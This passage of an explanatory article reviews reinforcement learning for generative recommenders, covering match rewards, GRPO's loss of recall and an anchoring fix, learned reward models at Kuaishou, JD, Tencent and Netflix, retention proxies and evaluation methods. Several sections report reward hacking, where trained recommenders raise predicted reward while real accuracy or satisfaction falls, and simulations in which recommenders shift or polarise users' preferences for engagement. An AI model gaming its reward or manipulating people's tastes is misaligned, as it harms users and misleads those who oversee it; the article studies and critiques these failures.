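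In the three-show example, show A has the most plays and the lowest ratings. A perfect imitator that samples its recommendations gets an average logged rating of 2.9. Adding a match reward with a KL penalty of λ = 0.1 raises A's share of recommendations from 60% to about 97% and lowers the average rating to 2.05. Published systems often use a penalty a hundred times weaker. A service that always shows the most likely title would already recommend A every time, so adding the reward would not lower its average rating in this example.

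### What match rewards achieve

Real models haven't learned the log perfectly, so a match reward can still improve their predictions. *S-GRec* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a hit@10 of 0.163 for MiniOneRec on Amazon office products, compared with 0.141 for TIGER and 0.112 for SASRec. MiniOneRec also starts from a pretrained language model, so the gain can't all be attributed to the reward.

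ReRe trains a language model to write the title of the next item. The model considers only titles in the catalogue and uses beam search so that all 16 candidates are different. Ordinary sampling kept producing the same few items, which left fewer distinct candidates to compare. On Amazon toys, ReRe's best version had an NDCG@10 of 0.076, against 0.061 for the best competing method. On industrial supplies it scored 0.126 against 0.114, and on Yelp's reviews of local businesses 0.027 against 0.025.

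Tan and colleagues also tried ReRe without an imitation stage. This worked better on both Amazon datasets than starting from a model already trained to imitate, but worse on Yelp, perhaps because language models know less about local businesses. A match reward can replace imitation on some datasets, which fits the argument that both teach the model to predict the log.

Tan and colleagues then tested two other rewards on the industrial dataset. One scored each candidate by its similarity in meaning to the logged item, and the other used SASRec's prediction. These rewards gave NDCG@10 of 0.039 and 0.041, compared with 0.122 for a plain match reward. Both rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, which they call reward hacking. That term fits if the aim is to predict the logged item, but the test counts only exact matches, so it favours the match reward by design and can't show which recommendations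 people would have liked more.

Match rewards also fail when matches are too rare. *Exploring Forum Post Retrieval with Generative Modeling* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender for Forum, Meta's new app for keen users of Facebook Groups. Its hit@10 was 0.0667 after supervised fine-tuning and fell to 0.0651 after a further thousand steps of GRPO. Adding MiniOneRec's ranking penalty made no difference. In about 95% of GRPO groups, no candidate matched the logged post, so every advantage in those groups was zero and the model barely changed.

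The Forum researchers give two explanations: matches are rare, and a three-token recommendation leaves reinforcement learning little to reorganise. The first looks stronger, because Chen and colleagues improved top-ten accuracy with GRPO on several datasets where items also have three tokens. At the start of their training, 11% to 42% of groups contained the logged item, depending on the dataset. The gain in NDCG@10 was close to zero on the dataset with 11%.

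Li, Liu and colleagues suggest giving partial credit when a candidate shares its leading tokens with the logged post. This would provide a usable signal in more groups, but the model would still learn to imitate the log.

### Better at the top and worse below

Most of these results concern the first ten recommendations. When a service uses a generative recommender only for retrieval, the rest of the list matters too. Taobao's search system, for example, passes 1,500 candidates to its ranker, which can move a good item up from 300th place.

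In November 2026, Chen and colleagues published a study of what GRPO does to this longer list. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to imitate purchases on each of five Amazon datasets, then applied MiniOneRec's version of GRPO for about 1,700 steps, with three random seeds. They calculated the exact rank of each test user's hidden item in the full catalogue. These are the results for office products, including the remedy they propose:

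| Training | NDCG@10 | Hit@10 | Hit@50 | Hit@500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.59% | 15.97% | 25.73% | 52.84% |
| With GRPO | 12.55% | 16.41% | 24.22% | 47.69% |
| With GRPO and anchoring | 12.64% | 16.89% | 26.27% | 52.14% |

GRPO improved the top of the list but made it worse from about 20th place down. Of the hidden items that the imitating model had ranked in its top 500, 22% dropped out of the top 500 after GRPO. The hidden items that the imitating model had ranked between 11th and 50th fell from a median of 26th place to 44th.

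On industrial supplies, hit@500 fell from 53.2% to 51.7%. The losses on beauty products, toys and sports equipment were under one point, and hit@500 on toys fell by only 0.04 points. The researchers used training settings developed for the office and industrial datasets on all five datasets, so the results on the other three may not be the best GRPO can achieve.

The objective itself can't explain the loss in hit rate. With a match reward and a KL penalty of weight λ, the ideal policy multiplies the imitating model's probability for each item a by exp(p(a)/λ), where p(a) is the true probability that the user chooses a next. This can move item a ahead of item b only if p(a) is higher than p(b). Every item that enters the top K is therefore more likely to be chosen than the one it replaces, so the expected hit rate can't fall at any K.

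In actual training, p(a) is unknown. Each history has one logged choice, and training treats the model's other candidates as wrong, even though they are the model's most plausible alternatives. Chen and colleagues give the example of black printer ink, which is a sensible suggestion for many people but rarely the next thing they buy.

In an invented example, ink is a candidate for 100 users, each with a group of 16 candidates that includes the logged item. Five of those users buy ink next. With the simple match reward, ink gets five upward pushes of 3.87 and 95 downward pushes of 0.26, for a net push of about −5. The net push would be positive only if ink were the logged item in more than one group in 16. An item that the model never generates gets no pushes, so it can overtake ink even if only one user in a thousand would buy it.

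All users share the same model, so these penalties also lower ink's score for people with similar histories, including some who are about to buy it. If ink isn't among the 16 candidates for one of these buyers, the group contains no match and provides no signal for restoring the score.

### Isolating the cause

To test this account, Chen and colleagues removed all the pushes down and kept the pushes up. Hit@500 on office products no longer fell, and was 1.2 points above the imitating model's, but the gain in the top ten disappeared too. When they kept only the pushes down, hit@500 fell by 19 to 21 points on the office and industrial datasets. With both kinds of push, the same version of GRPO had lost 6.4 points on office and 1.5 on industrial. The pushes down therefore cause the loss, but they also help to produce the gain in the top ten by lowering the items that compete with the logged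 one.

The researchers next used DPO to vary which items training penalised. When the rejected item came from the imitating model's own best candidates, hit@500 on office products fell by 4.1 points. Hit@500 didn't fall when the rejected item was drawn at random from the whole catalogue, although hit rates at intermediate depths fell by up to 2.2 points. So the damage deep in the list comes from penalising plausible items, and it isn't specific to GRPO.

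The researchers could also predict which users would be affected. Before any reinforcement learning, they calculated the advantages of the imitating model's top 16 candidates for every training example and added them up for each item. For 45% of the test users on office products, the next item had a negative total. After GRPO, hit@500 fell by 27.4 points for users whose next item had one of the most negative totals, and rose by about three points for those whose next item had a positive total. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the researchers calculated the totals before the loss occurred.

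Other companies have seen parts of the same pattern. Chen and colleagues cite Pinterest's PinGER, whose recall collapsed when training left out a term that tied the model to its pretrained version.

### Anchoring the rest of the list

GRPO's usual KL penalty doesn't prevent this loss, because it is calculated only on the group of candidates the model generates (the rollout). Chen and colleagues add a similar penalty, which they call out-of-rollout anchoring, for items outside that group.

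For each history, the method draws 16 items that the model didn't generate but that share one or two leading tokens with a candidate. It takes the current model and the imitating model, rescales each model's probabilities over these items to add up to one, and penalises the KL divergence of the current model from the imitating one.

With only two items, the imitating model might give ink a probability of 0.02 and a stapler 0.01, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. If reinforcement learning halves both, the rescaled values stay the same and the penalty is zero. If it cuts ink to 0.005 and keeps the stapler at 0.01, the rescaled values become 1/3 and 2/3, and the divergence is 0.23. The model can thus move probability towards its top candidates without penalty as long as it keeps the remaining items in proportion.

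Anchoring recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points of hit@500 that GRPO had lost on office products, and kept the gain at the top of the ranking. On the other four datasets, hit@500 returned to the imitating model's level or slightly above. On office products, the loss among users whose next item had received the most penalties shrank from 23.4 points to 3.1.

These tests all use logged data, with catalogues of 3,459 to 18,357 items. In the office dataset, 500 items are 14% of the catalogue, so the effect could differ on a service with millions of items and a ranker after the retrieval model.

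Anchoring preserves the order that imitation learned, and the test again measures whether the model can find the logged item. Anchoring therefore repairs a fault in the training method without changing what the model is trained to predict. Chen and colleagues suggest a reward that accepts several items per user, such as the choices of people with similar histories. Training would then no longer treat every unchosen item as a mistake, but popular choices that people later regret would still count as correct.

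### OneRec's predicted preferences

OneRec changes the target by using a reward model called the P-Score, a neural network with a separate branch for each kind of response, including clicks, long views and likes. A final layer combines the branches with information about the user and the video to produce a score, which is trained to predict all the responses at once. The network can combine the branches differently for each person, but Kuaishou's engineers still choose how much each response counts.

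In the *OneRec Technical Report*, the system generates 512 videos for each of a random 1% of the users in the post-training data, scores them and trains on the scores with a modified GRPO. The modification limits updates from candidates with negative advantages, because those updates can become large enough to destabilise training. OneRec has no KL penalty. Alongside this reinforcement learning, it continues to imitate logged choices, after discarding the half of sessions with the least viewing.

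Adding the P-Score reward to the model raised watch time by 0.21% on Kuaishou's main app and 0.71% on the lighter one, and raised the number of videos viewed by 0.17% and 0.35%. An earlier experiment rewarded only the predicted chance that someone would view the video. With 32 candidates, that reward raised watch time from 1.6% to 3.2% above the existing system's, but lowered the number of videos viewed from 4.2% to 9.9% below. OneRec's developers acknowledge that a gain in watch time doesn't necessarily mean better recommendations.

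They also found what they call slight reward hacking. Training on the current model's own candidates raised the predicted reward by 5.6% compared with training on candidates from the pretrained model, but time spent in the app rose by only 0.04%.

After reinforcement learning, fewer than half of the semantic IDs that OneRec generated belonged to a real video. The developers attribute this to the penalties, which concentrated probability on the output that was already most likely and left other valid tokens about as unlikely as invalid ones. They added a reward for valid IDs. When they applied it only to the five most probable outputs, those five soon became valid every time, but the share of valid IDs across all outputs rose and then fell. Applying it to five random outputs instead raised that share to 95%.

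OneRec also showed more videos from content farms, which repost and clip other people's material, unless the company filtered them out afterwards. The P-Score had evidently rated these videos highly. The developers separately reduced the reward for them whenever their share exceeded a set level, which cut their exposure by 9.6% while watch time stayed stable.

OneRec's live test suggests that the reward model was more useful for choosing among the generator's recommendations than for training the generator. Time spent on the main app rose by 0.54% when the reward model selected from those recommendations. Without that selection, it rose by 0.01%, while likes fell by 2% and follows by 2.9%.

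### Rewards at JD and Tencent

GenRec, JD's product recommender, uses a reward model that gives each generated product a preference score between 0 and 1. Zou and colleagues found that GenRec could get a reasonable score by generating products irrelevant to the user, so they set the reward to zero for products below a relevance threshold. A product the user actually clicked or ordered gets the highest reward in its group, whatever the reward model predicted. The loss also includes a term that trains GenRec to keep imitating logged clicks and orders.

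After supervised fine-tuning, hit@50 was 0.719. Further training with the relevance threshold raised it to 0.744 and increased the average predicted reward of the top recommendation by 18%. Without the threshold, the predicted reward still rose by 4%, but hit@50 fell to 0.702. This drop resembles the recall loss that Chen and colleagues measured, although here a faulty reward may also have contributed.

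In a month of live tests, the version with only supervised fine-tuning raised clicks by 8.5% and transactions by 7.3% over JD's existing system. Reinforcement learning increased these gains to 9.5% and 8.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came before training included the preference reward. Clicks and transactions also don't measure whether customers were glad they had bought the product.

A new target can also serve the company more than the user. Jiang and colleagues' S-GRec recommends advertisements on Tencent's WeChat Channels, and its main reward is the revenue the company expects from showing an ad. A second reward comes from a language model trained to judge whether the ad suits the user's interests. In tests on Amazon data, a match with the logged item stood in for revenue. Simply adding the two rewards in these tests cut hit@10 by 45% on office products and 63% on industrial supplies.

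S-GRec therefore uses the language model's judgement only when it pushes an ad's probability in the same direction as the revenue reward, and otherwise follows the revenue reward alone. In the live advertising system, the two agreed only 49.8% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. In the live test, S-GRec nevertheless raised the value of sales by 1.19% and lowered the rate of dislikes by 2%, so users may have benefited somewhat from the cases where the two rewards agreed.

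### Do reward models know what people like?

A preference reward is only as accurate as the model that predicts it. Chidambaram and colleagues compared a learned reward model with three simple predictions: the user's average rating, the item's average rating and the average of all ratings. They measured error in two ways on each of four datasets.

The learned model had the lowest error on two of the datasets. On MovieLens 20M, its mean absolute error was 0.7307, practically tied with the 0.7320 from predicting each item's average rating. On Netflix's data, its mean absolute error was 9% lower than that from predicting each user's average rating, the best simple prediction. On Amazon Books, its squared error was 52% higher than that from predicting each item's average rating. People rate so few of the available titles that the model's predictions for nearly all the others are guesses.

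This reward model was a small network attached to a recommender that represented items only by their IDs, so the result doesn't show that all reward models are this weak. According to the paper, PPO and DPO should do better where a reward model can reliably score items that users haven't tried.

Chidambaram and colleagues then used PPO and DPO to train recommenders against the reward model. The table shows the change in NDCG@10 and in the average reward-model score of each method's recommendations. Changes are relative to plain imitation on the public datasets and to linear reward weighting on the Netflix data.

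| Dataset | PPO: NDCG@10 | PPO: predicted reward | DPO: NDCG@10 | DPO: predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | −76.8% | +15.8% | −93.0% | −12.8% |
| MovieLens 20M | −33.6% | +0.4% | −88.8% | +17.7% |
| Amazon Books | −71.3% | +4.0% | −97.6% | +13.5% |
| Netflix | −4.9% | +13.4% | −99.3% | +19.2% |

They say that DPO and PPO both collapsed on all four datasets because of reward hacking, and that the two got the highest reward model scores on every dataset. DPO did collapse on all four. PPO's fall of 4.9% on Netflix's data is not a collapse, although its hit@50 there fell by 35.7%, another case where the damage was greater further down the list.

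The predicted rewards also support the reward-hacking explanation less consistently than the paper claims. PPO and DPO had the two highest predicted rewards only on Amazon Books. On MovieLens 1M, DPO had the lowest predicted reward of any method. Its predicted reward and accuracy both fell, so reward hacking can't explain that failure. On MovieLens 20M, PPO lost a third of its accuracy for almost no increase in predicted reward, and both forms of reward weighting had higher predicted rewards than PPO. Exponential weighting also had a higher predicted reward than PPO on Netflix's data.

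Reward hacking still explains several of the other results well, such as PPO on MovieLens 1M and DPO on Amazon Books, where the predicted reward rose as accuracy collapsed. Unstable training may account for the rest. DPO can lower its loss while both items in a pair become less likely. When the model generates both items, a user may not have chosen either of them.

A reward model that learns little more than each item's average rating would train the recommender to show everyone the same highly rated titles. Such a recommender would do badly on a hidden-item test whether or not people enjoyed those titles. To tell poor recommendations from good but unfamiliar ones, researchers would have to show some of them to users and ask whether they liked them.

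### Training GenPage on whole pages

Netflix's GenPage team is exploring reinforcement learning as an alternative to the weighted classification it has tested live. A separate model predicts the total reward of a homepage, including pages that no member has seen. GenPage generates pages, this model scores them, and Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that corrects some of its biases, trains GenPage towards the higher-scoring ones. Extra rules reward pages with a proper row structure and discourage placing commercially important rows too low.

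Wang and colleagues use a KL penalty to keep GenPage close to its pretrained version. This also keeps its pages close to the production system's pages, which the reward model was trained on. The penalty limits reward hacking, but also how far the new pages can depart from the old ones. If the production system rarely shows a certain kind of documentary, the reward model has little data on it, and the penalty makes GenPage less likely to show it.

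Predicted reward rose steadily during training. The team acknowledges that this evidence is largely circular, because they used the same reward model to train and evaluate GenPage. They suggest evaluating it with a separate reward model that is never used in training.

The pages also became more diverse, measured by how much their titles differed from one another, though the reward didn't include diversity. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that GenPage was learning to optimise the page as a whole, which is plausible. If a member wants a thriller on half of evenings and a comedy on the other half, a page with two thrillers suits them half the time, while a page with one of each suits them every evening. A model that values each title separately could easily miss the benefit of offering both.

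However, poor matches for the member also make the titles on a page less alike, and an imperfect reward model might not penalize them. Netflix had not tested this version of GenPage on members when the paper was written, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

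## Rewarding long-term return to the service

Judging recommendations by clicks and watch time can reward ones that users later regret, so many companies now measure whether users keep coming back, which takes longer to observe. Netflix has a financial reason to do this. Its members pay a subscription that lets them play any title at no extra charge, so its income depends more on whether they stay than on how much they watch. According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Netflix's recommender optimises signals such as plays and thumbs ratings as proxies for long-term retention. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, call retention their "north star".

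### Replacing retention with a proxy

Retention itself is a poor reward. A Netflix member may see hundreds of titles in a month but decides at most once whether to renew, and a price rise or a lost job can settle that decision regardless of what Netflix recommended. Return visits happen more often, but Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, report that at Google these too are sparse and only weakly connected to any single recommendation.

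Suppose 97% of members renew each month and a better recommender would raise that to 97.1%. By a common rule of thumb, a live test would need about 466,000 members in each group (16 × 0.97 × 0.03 / 0.001²) to detect the change reliably. Evaluating a single recommender would take that many members, so evaluating each title this way would be impractical.

Netflix therefore gives each recommendation a proxy reward based on behaviour such as playing a series, finishing it and giving it a thumbs-up. GenRec and GenPage both take their rewards from a system that Pan, Tang and two colleagues presented in 2023. The engineers hypothesise which behaviour reflects satisfaction, define a new reward from it, train a recommender on that reward and test it live. If a member hasn't yet finished or rated the series, a separate model predicts whether they will, and the reward uses the prediction.

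The live test matters because the proxy can be wrong. Pan and colleagues report that models with better offline scores often bring no improvement in live tests, or make the long-term measures worse. They attribute this to a reward that doesn't fully match long-term satisfaction.

### Two plays of equal length

Li and colleagues say that GenRec's reward models give higher values to engagements that encourage members to return, explore more of the catalogue or stay engaged over time.

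Here is an invented example. Two members with similar histories each watch 45 minutes of a different series. The first tries a documentary later that week and is back within three days. The second does neither. A model trained on past members estimates the log-odds that someone will still be active two months later:

log-odds = −0.4 + 0.5 (long play) + 0.8 (tried another genre) + 0.9 (returned within three days)

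For the first member this is 1.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86. For the second it is 0.1, which corresponds to 0.52. If these probabilities become the rewards and training weights each play in proportion to its reward, the first member's play counts about 1.6 times as much as the second's. A reward based on watch time would weight the two plays equally.

But the model has only learned that exploration and return are correlated. Suppose half of all members are enthusiasts and half are casual viewers, and that 90% of enthusiasts and 50% of casual viewers stay whatever they watch. Enthusiasts explore after 60% of plays and casual viewers after 20%. Among members who explored, the share who stay is then (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.8, or 80%. Among those who didn't, it is 63%. Exploration appears to raise retention by 17 percentage points, though in this example it has no effect.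 A recommender trained on this reward would give extra weight to whatever enthusiasts watch.

Published evidence for such proxies often has this weakness. In Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?*, the researcher Guy Aridor says that more diverse viewing is strongly correlated with good long-run outcomes on other streaming platforms. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that saving items and engaging deeply with varied content were among the best predictors of retention, while heavy shallow browsing was often a misleading signal after controlling for how much users had been shown. Users also came back sooner after longer sessions, by a median of about 2.7 hours when sessions were split at 20 minutes. The paper calls this result observational, and it could easily arise because keen users have both longer sessions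 and shorter gaps between them.

A reward for exploration is also open to reward hacking, since a page that suits members badly might lead them to try more genres in search of something better.

Live tests give stronger evidence. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts a delayed reward from all the information available so far, which avoids waiting weeks for the final outcome. An earlier version (2025) reports a test on podcast recommendations at Spotify. Per display of a show, active days over the following 60 days rose by 7% and return days by over 10%, while users discovered slightly fewer shows. Optimising for discoveries would have ruled out this change. Listeners who go back to a podcast for two months probably like it, so the new target was very likely closer to user benefit than the old one.

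### When retention tracks benefit

When people can leave a service easily, have alternatives and can judge what it does for them, their return is good evidence that they benefit from it. Under these conditions, people who find that the service wastes their evenings will stop using it, and a company that rewards retention will learn to avoid wasting their time.

Even then, retention shows only that the service is better than the alternative. In the two-system model, a user who correctly foresees how a visit will go returns to a service worth 1 per visit as reliably as to one worth 5. Retention can also miss a benefit, since a member who joins for one series, loves it and cancels will look like a failure.

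People can keep paying for a subscription through inertia. Stanford GSB describes research on newspaper subscriptions in which around half of the people who took an auto-renewing contract ended up paying for a subscription they didn't want. Each month, there was a 72% chance that they wouldn't cancel. At that rate, 37% would still be paying after three months, and a company that measured only renewals would count all of them as retained.

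Return visits avoid this problem, since people don't open an app through inertia in quite the same way. But they can reflect habit, or that someone's friends use only that network. Like long sessions, they can also reflect a loss of self-control. Redenbaugh (2022) describes a viewer who plans to watch one episode before bed, fails to stop the next from starting automatically and decides that one more won't hurt. If this happens every night, the viewer's retention is high even though they keep watching more than they planned.

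GenPage's reward system favours one-night binges, but Li and colleagues worry that a model trained on raw behaviour might recommend too much binge-watching and too little discovery. These views are compatible because a binge can be good evidence that someone likes a series, even if they don't want to binge every evening. A reward for wider exploration may correct some of the imbalance, but it wouldn't detect when a viewer wanted to stop watching.

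### Rewards for games and new releases

Netflix also uses GenRec's reward-weighted loss to balance content types. Suppose a film play has a retention reward of 0.8 and a game session has one of 0.6. If Netflix multiplies the reward for games by 1.5, the game session's reward rises to 0.9 and the session counts for more in the loss than the film play, although neither has become better for the member.

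Li and colleagues give business objectives as the reason, including fair exposure across content types. Such exposure could still help members. A recommender that has rarely shown games has little evidence about who would enjoy them, and a temporary boost would provide some. The boost is harder to justify if it continues after members have seen the games and ignored them. A single combined weight does not distinguish these cases, so engineers would need to keep the two kinds of reward separate to know how much the boost worsens recommendations for members.

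### Planning over many sessions

So far each reward has applied to one recommendation. Reinforcement learning can instead maximise the total over a long series of recommendations:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward from the first session, r₂ from the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later sessions. A recommender with γ = 0 is called myopic because it optimizes only the current session's reward.

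A long horizon can reward the recommender for changing the user's tastes. Suppose someone likes documentaries, which earn a reward of 0.5 per session. Angry political videos earn 0.3 for the first three sessions, then 0.8 once the person has developed a taste for them. With γ = 1, ten sessions of documentaries earn 5.0, while ten sessions of political videos earn 0.9 + 5.6 = 6.5. A myopic recommender would choose documentaries, but one that plans for all ten sessions would choose the videos, even though they are worth only 3.0 by the person's original tastes.

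Netflix's two systems don't plan this far ahead. GenRec's weights apply to one engagement at a time, and GenPage's experimental reinforcement learning optimises one homepage. However, a retention proxy can reward a recommendation that changed a user, if the change made them return more often.

### Simulated users whose preferences move

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested this incentive on simulated users. It represents each user's preferences and each item as a direction, like a compass bearing, and users value an item more the closer its direction is to their own. All the users start near 130°. At each step the recommender offers a selection of items, the user picks one, and the user's preferences then drift towards those the user expects the recommender to satisfy.

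The users also choose more consistently in some places than in others. A parameter β controls this consistency and has two peaks, 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. If one item is worth 1 to the user and another 0, the user picks the better one 73% of the time when β = 1 and 98% when β = 4. Users near 270° are therefore easier to predict, and a recommender gets more engagement by moving people there.

The researchers trained a myopic recommender and a long-horizon one. They then valued the same choices in two further ways, by users' initial preferences and by what they call "natural" preferences, which users would have developed with random recommendations. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated runs for both recommenders and for others that the researchers penalised for moving users away from these two baselines.

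| Preferences used to value the choices | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The myopic recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, though less strongly, so a service can't eliminate the problem just by not planning ahead.

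The penalty worked, but it reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which Carroll and colleagues understate by calling the loss slight. The good scores in the other two rows are unsurprising, because the penalised recommender was trained to raise them.

A real company can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a transformer to infer them from what simulated users saw and chose. Penalised training against this model worked almost as well. But the model overestimated the unpenalised long-horizon recommender's score by initial preferences, giving 1.28 when the true value was −0.08. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher.

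Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the recommender would act on its incentive to shift users' preferences. Their experiment shows that this can happen and that a penalty can reduce it, but it can't show how common the behaviour is. They say that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

### Learning to polarise

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a political feed. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates users' opinions to increase long-term engagement. Tampering is learnable if the recommender can affect opinions in a way that raises its reward. A recommender exploits tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if its choices didn't affect users' preferences.

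In the simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to each of five users, who range from strong left to strong right. Each recommendation is an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and a click is the reward. The strong-left user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two sources. When the recommender shows partisan users an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking articles from their own side rises, up to 75%. This rule simplifies findings that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

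A rough calculation shows the incentive. The strong-left user would click on an average of 12 out of 30 left-wing articles. If eight right-wing articles were enough to raise the user's 40% click rate on left-wing articles to the maximum, showing those eight first and then 22 left-wing ones would produce about 17 clicks, 0.8 from the right-wing articles and 16.5 from the left-wing ones.

The researchers used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each possible recommendation. With partisan users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their side. It then showed them mostly content from the opposing side until the halfway point, and mostly content from their own side after that. It used the same strategy for left-wing and right-wing users, with the sides reversed, and didn't polarise the centrist user. Its strategy was also the same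 for users it hadn't been trained on.

A simpler recommender earned similar rewards by making its first ten recommendations at random and then staying with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that a good policy needn't exploit tampering. This is encouraging, but the simpler recommender also polarised users by accident, since about three of its ten random recommendations would come from the opposing side. A recommender that never polarised users would make a cleaner comparison.

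One possible safeguard is to score recommendations using a stored model of the user's earlier preferences, so that changing those preferences does not raise the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that this would serve people badly when their interests change for other reasons. For example, someone who became interested in politics on their own would still be recommended very little political content.

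### Users who resist, and evidence from a live platform

Simulated users in both experiments accept whatever influence the recommender has on them. Two theoretical papers from 2025 consider people who push back. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user starts with opinion x₀ and the platform keeps recommending content with opinion u₀. A passive user's opinion settles at

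ηx₀ + (1 − η)u₀

where η is the weight of the original opinion. If someone starts at −1, strongly against a proposal, the platform keeps showing content at +1, and η is 0.7, they end up at −0.4. A user who gradually stops using the platform returns to −1, and one who only cuts back can keep the drift within a chosen limit. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) finds that users who sometimes ignore recommendations can, under certain conditions, stop them from directly affecting their opinions in the long run.

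If people did behave like this, a retention reward would discourage some harmful influence, because users who noticed it would visit less. But users may not notice influence that changes their tastes slowly, because the change may feel like their own. People with weak self-control would also find it hardest to cut back.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment on a real platform, which ran a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, and the recommender learned from this and altered the mix of categories in their feeds. The platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. The researchers used several patterns in the data to distinguish this effect of the recommender from simple persuasion or novelty.

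The experiment shows that a recommender can turn a brief change in behaviour into a lasting one. The platform's staff started the campaign, so the experiment doesn't show a recommender learning to change people for profit. The campaign may also have revealed interests that users already had, in which case some of them were probably better off. Brief changes don't always last, either. In GenPage's live test, Wang and colleagues found that a member's latest actions quickly changed the recommendations, but after a day or two they again reflected the member's long-term preferences.

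### Harmful shifts and new tastes

Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of tampering doesn't require harm. Unlike the short-sighted curator in Knight's model, a far-sighted one would keep playing some unfamiliar jazz because listeners would come to enjoy it. Under the definition, that curator exploits tampering, and a penalty based on listeners' initial preferences would discourage playing the jazz.

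*Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that preferences change naturally and focuses on large or rapid shifts driven mainly by the system, especially those that leave people worse off. It proposes comparing a person's expected preferences under a recommender with those under a baseline policy, then limiting both the total divergence over time and the size of any single step. This would leave room for gradual discovery, but a new love of jazz and a new taste for angry videos could count equally against these limits. The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is random recommendations, almost any specialised interest appears to be caused by the system.

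The direction of a shift therefore matters as well as its size, and engagement can't show the direction, because both listeners and angry viewers click more. A service could ask people whether they are glad about the change. Their answers may reflect the new taste itself, so it would help to ask again after a break from the service, when some of its influence may have worn off. Asking beforehand would be better still, because a listener who tells a service that they want to get into jazz agrees to the change while they still have their old tastes.

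## Testing whether a recommender serves its users better

Asking people whether they are glad about a recommendation is slow and expensive, so researchers usually test recommenders on logged choices. This is circular if the aim is to improve on those choices, because imitation trains a model to predict them, and hit@K and NDCG@K measure how well it does so. A model that recommends something better than the logged choice gets a lower score.

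In this invented example, two models each recommend one title to five users. The numbers in brackets are the ratings the users gave, or would give if they watched the title.

| User | Logged choice | Imitating model | Steering model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Thriller (2) | Thriller (2) | Drama (4) |
| Ben | Thriller (2) | Thriller (2) | Documentary (5) |
| Carla | Comedy (3) | Thriller (2) | Drama (4) |
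| Dev | Drama (5) | Drama (5) | Drama (5) |
| Eva | Documentary (5) | Documentary (5) | Comedy (5) |

The imitating model matches four of the five logged choices, so its hit@1 is 0.8, against 0.2 for the steering model. But its recommendations would get an average rating of 3.2, against 4.6 for the steering model's. Scoring longer lists shrinks the imitating model's lead in matching logged choices but doesn't entirely remove it. If each model put the logged choice second whenever it didn't put it first, both would have a hit@2 of 1, but NDCG@2 would be 0.93 for the imitating model and 0.70 for the steering model.

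Log-based tests can't distinguish a bad recommendation from a good one that the user never had the chance to pick, but they can still catch faults. A model that rarely finds anything people choose is probably broken, and these tests also showed that GRPO loses recall deep in the list.

### Counting only highly rated choices

Chidambaram and colleagues count only hidden items that the user rated at least 4.5, to test whether a model finds items people would rate highly. In the example, this leaves Dev and Eva and drops Ana, Ben and Carla, the three users with the most to gain from a better recommendation. The imitating model now scores 1 and the steering model 0.5, although Eva would like both models' recommendations equally.

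The filtering also removes a lot of data. MovieLens 1M has 6,040 users but only 1,530 filtered test cases, and MovieLens 20M has 138,493 users and 40,667 cases. More importantly, a title the service never showed a user can't become a test case, however much that user would have enjoyed it.

The test also uses the same signal as training. Reward weighting trains the model to favour highly rated choices, and the filtered test then measures how well it finds them. For the Netflix data, the researchers tested on sequences with high rewards. If that reward overvalued binges, training would favour binges and the test would count them as successes. Engineers could expose some of these errors by training on one signal, such as watch time, and filtering the test by another, such as thumbs ratings, though the test would still cover only what people had chosen.

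### Estimating how another recommender would have done

Off-policy evaluation uses one recommender's log to estimate the average reward another would have earned. It keeps the visits where the two would have recommended the same item, and gives more weight to those where the logged recommendation was unlikely:

estimated value = Σ(reward/p) / Σ(1/p)

Here p is the service's probability of making the logged recommendation. Suppose a service shows each of 100 users either title A, with probability 0.8, or title B, with probability 0.2, and asks them all whether they were satisfied. A new model would show A to 50 of them and B to the other 50.

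- Among the first 50, the service showed A to 40, and 20 were satisfied.
- Among the other 50, it showed B to 10, and 7 were satisfied.

Each visit in the first group counts 1.25 times and each in the second counts five times, so the estimate is (25 + 35)/(50 + 50), or 60%. Averaging the 50 matching visits without weights would give 54%, because B would get too little weight.

The estimate is self-normalised because it divides by the total weight instead of the number of users. If the service had by chance shown B to only eight users, six of them satisfied, the self-normalised estimate would be 61%, while dividing by the 100 users would give 55%. Self-normalising does introduce a small bias, though.

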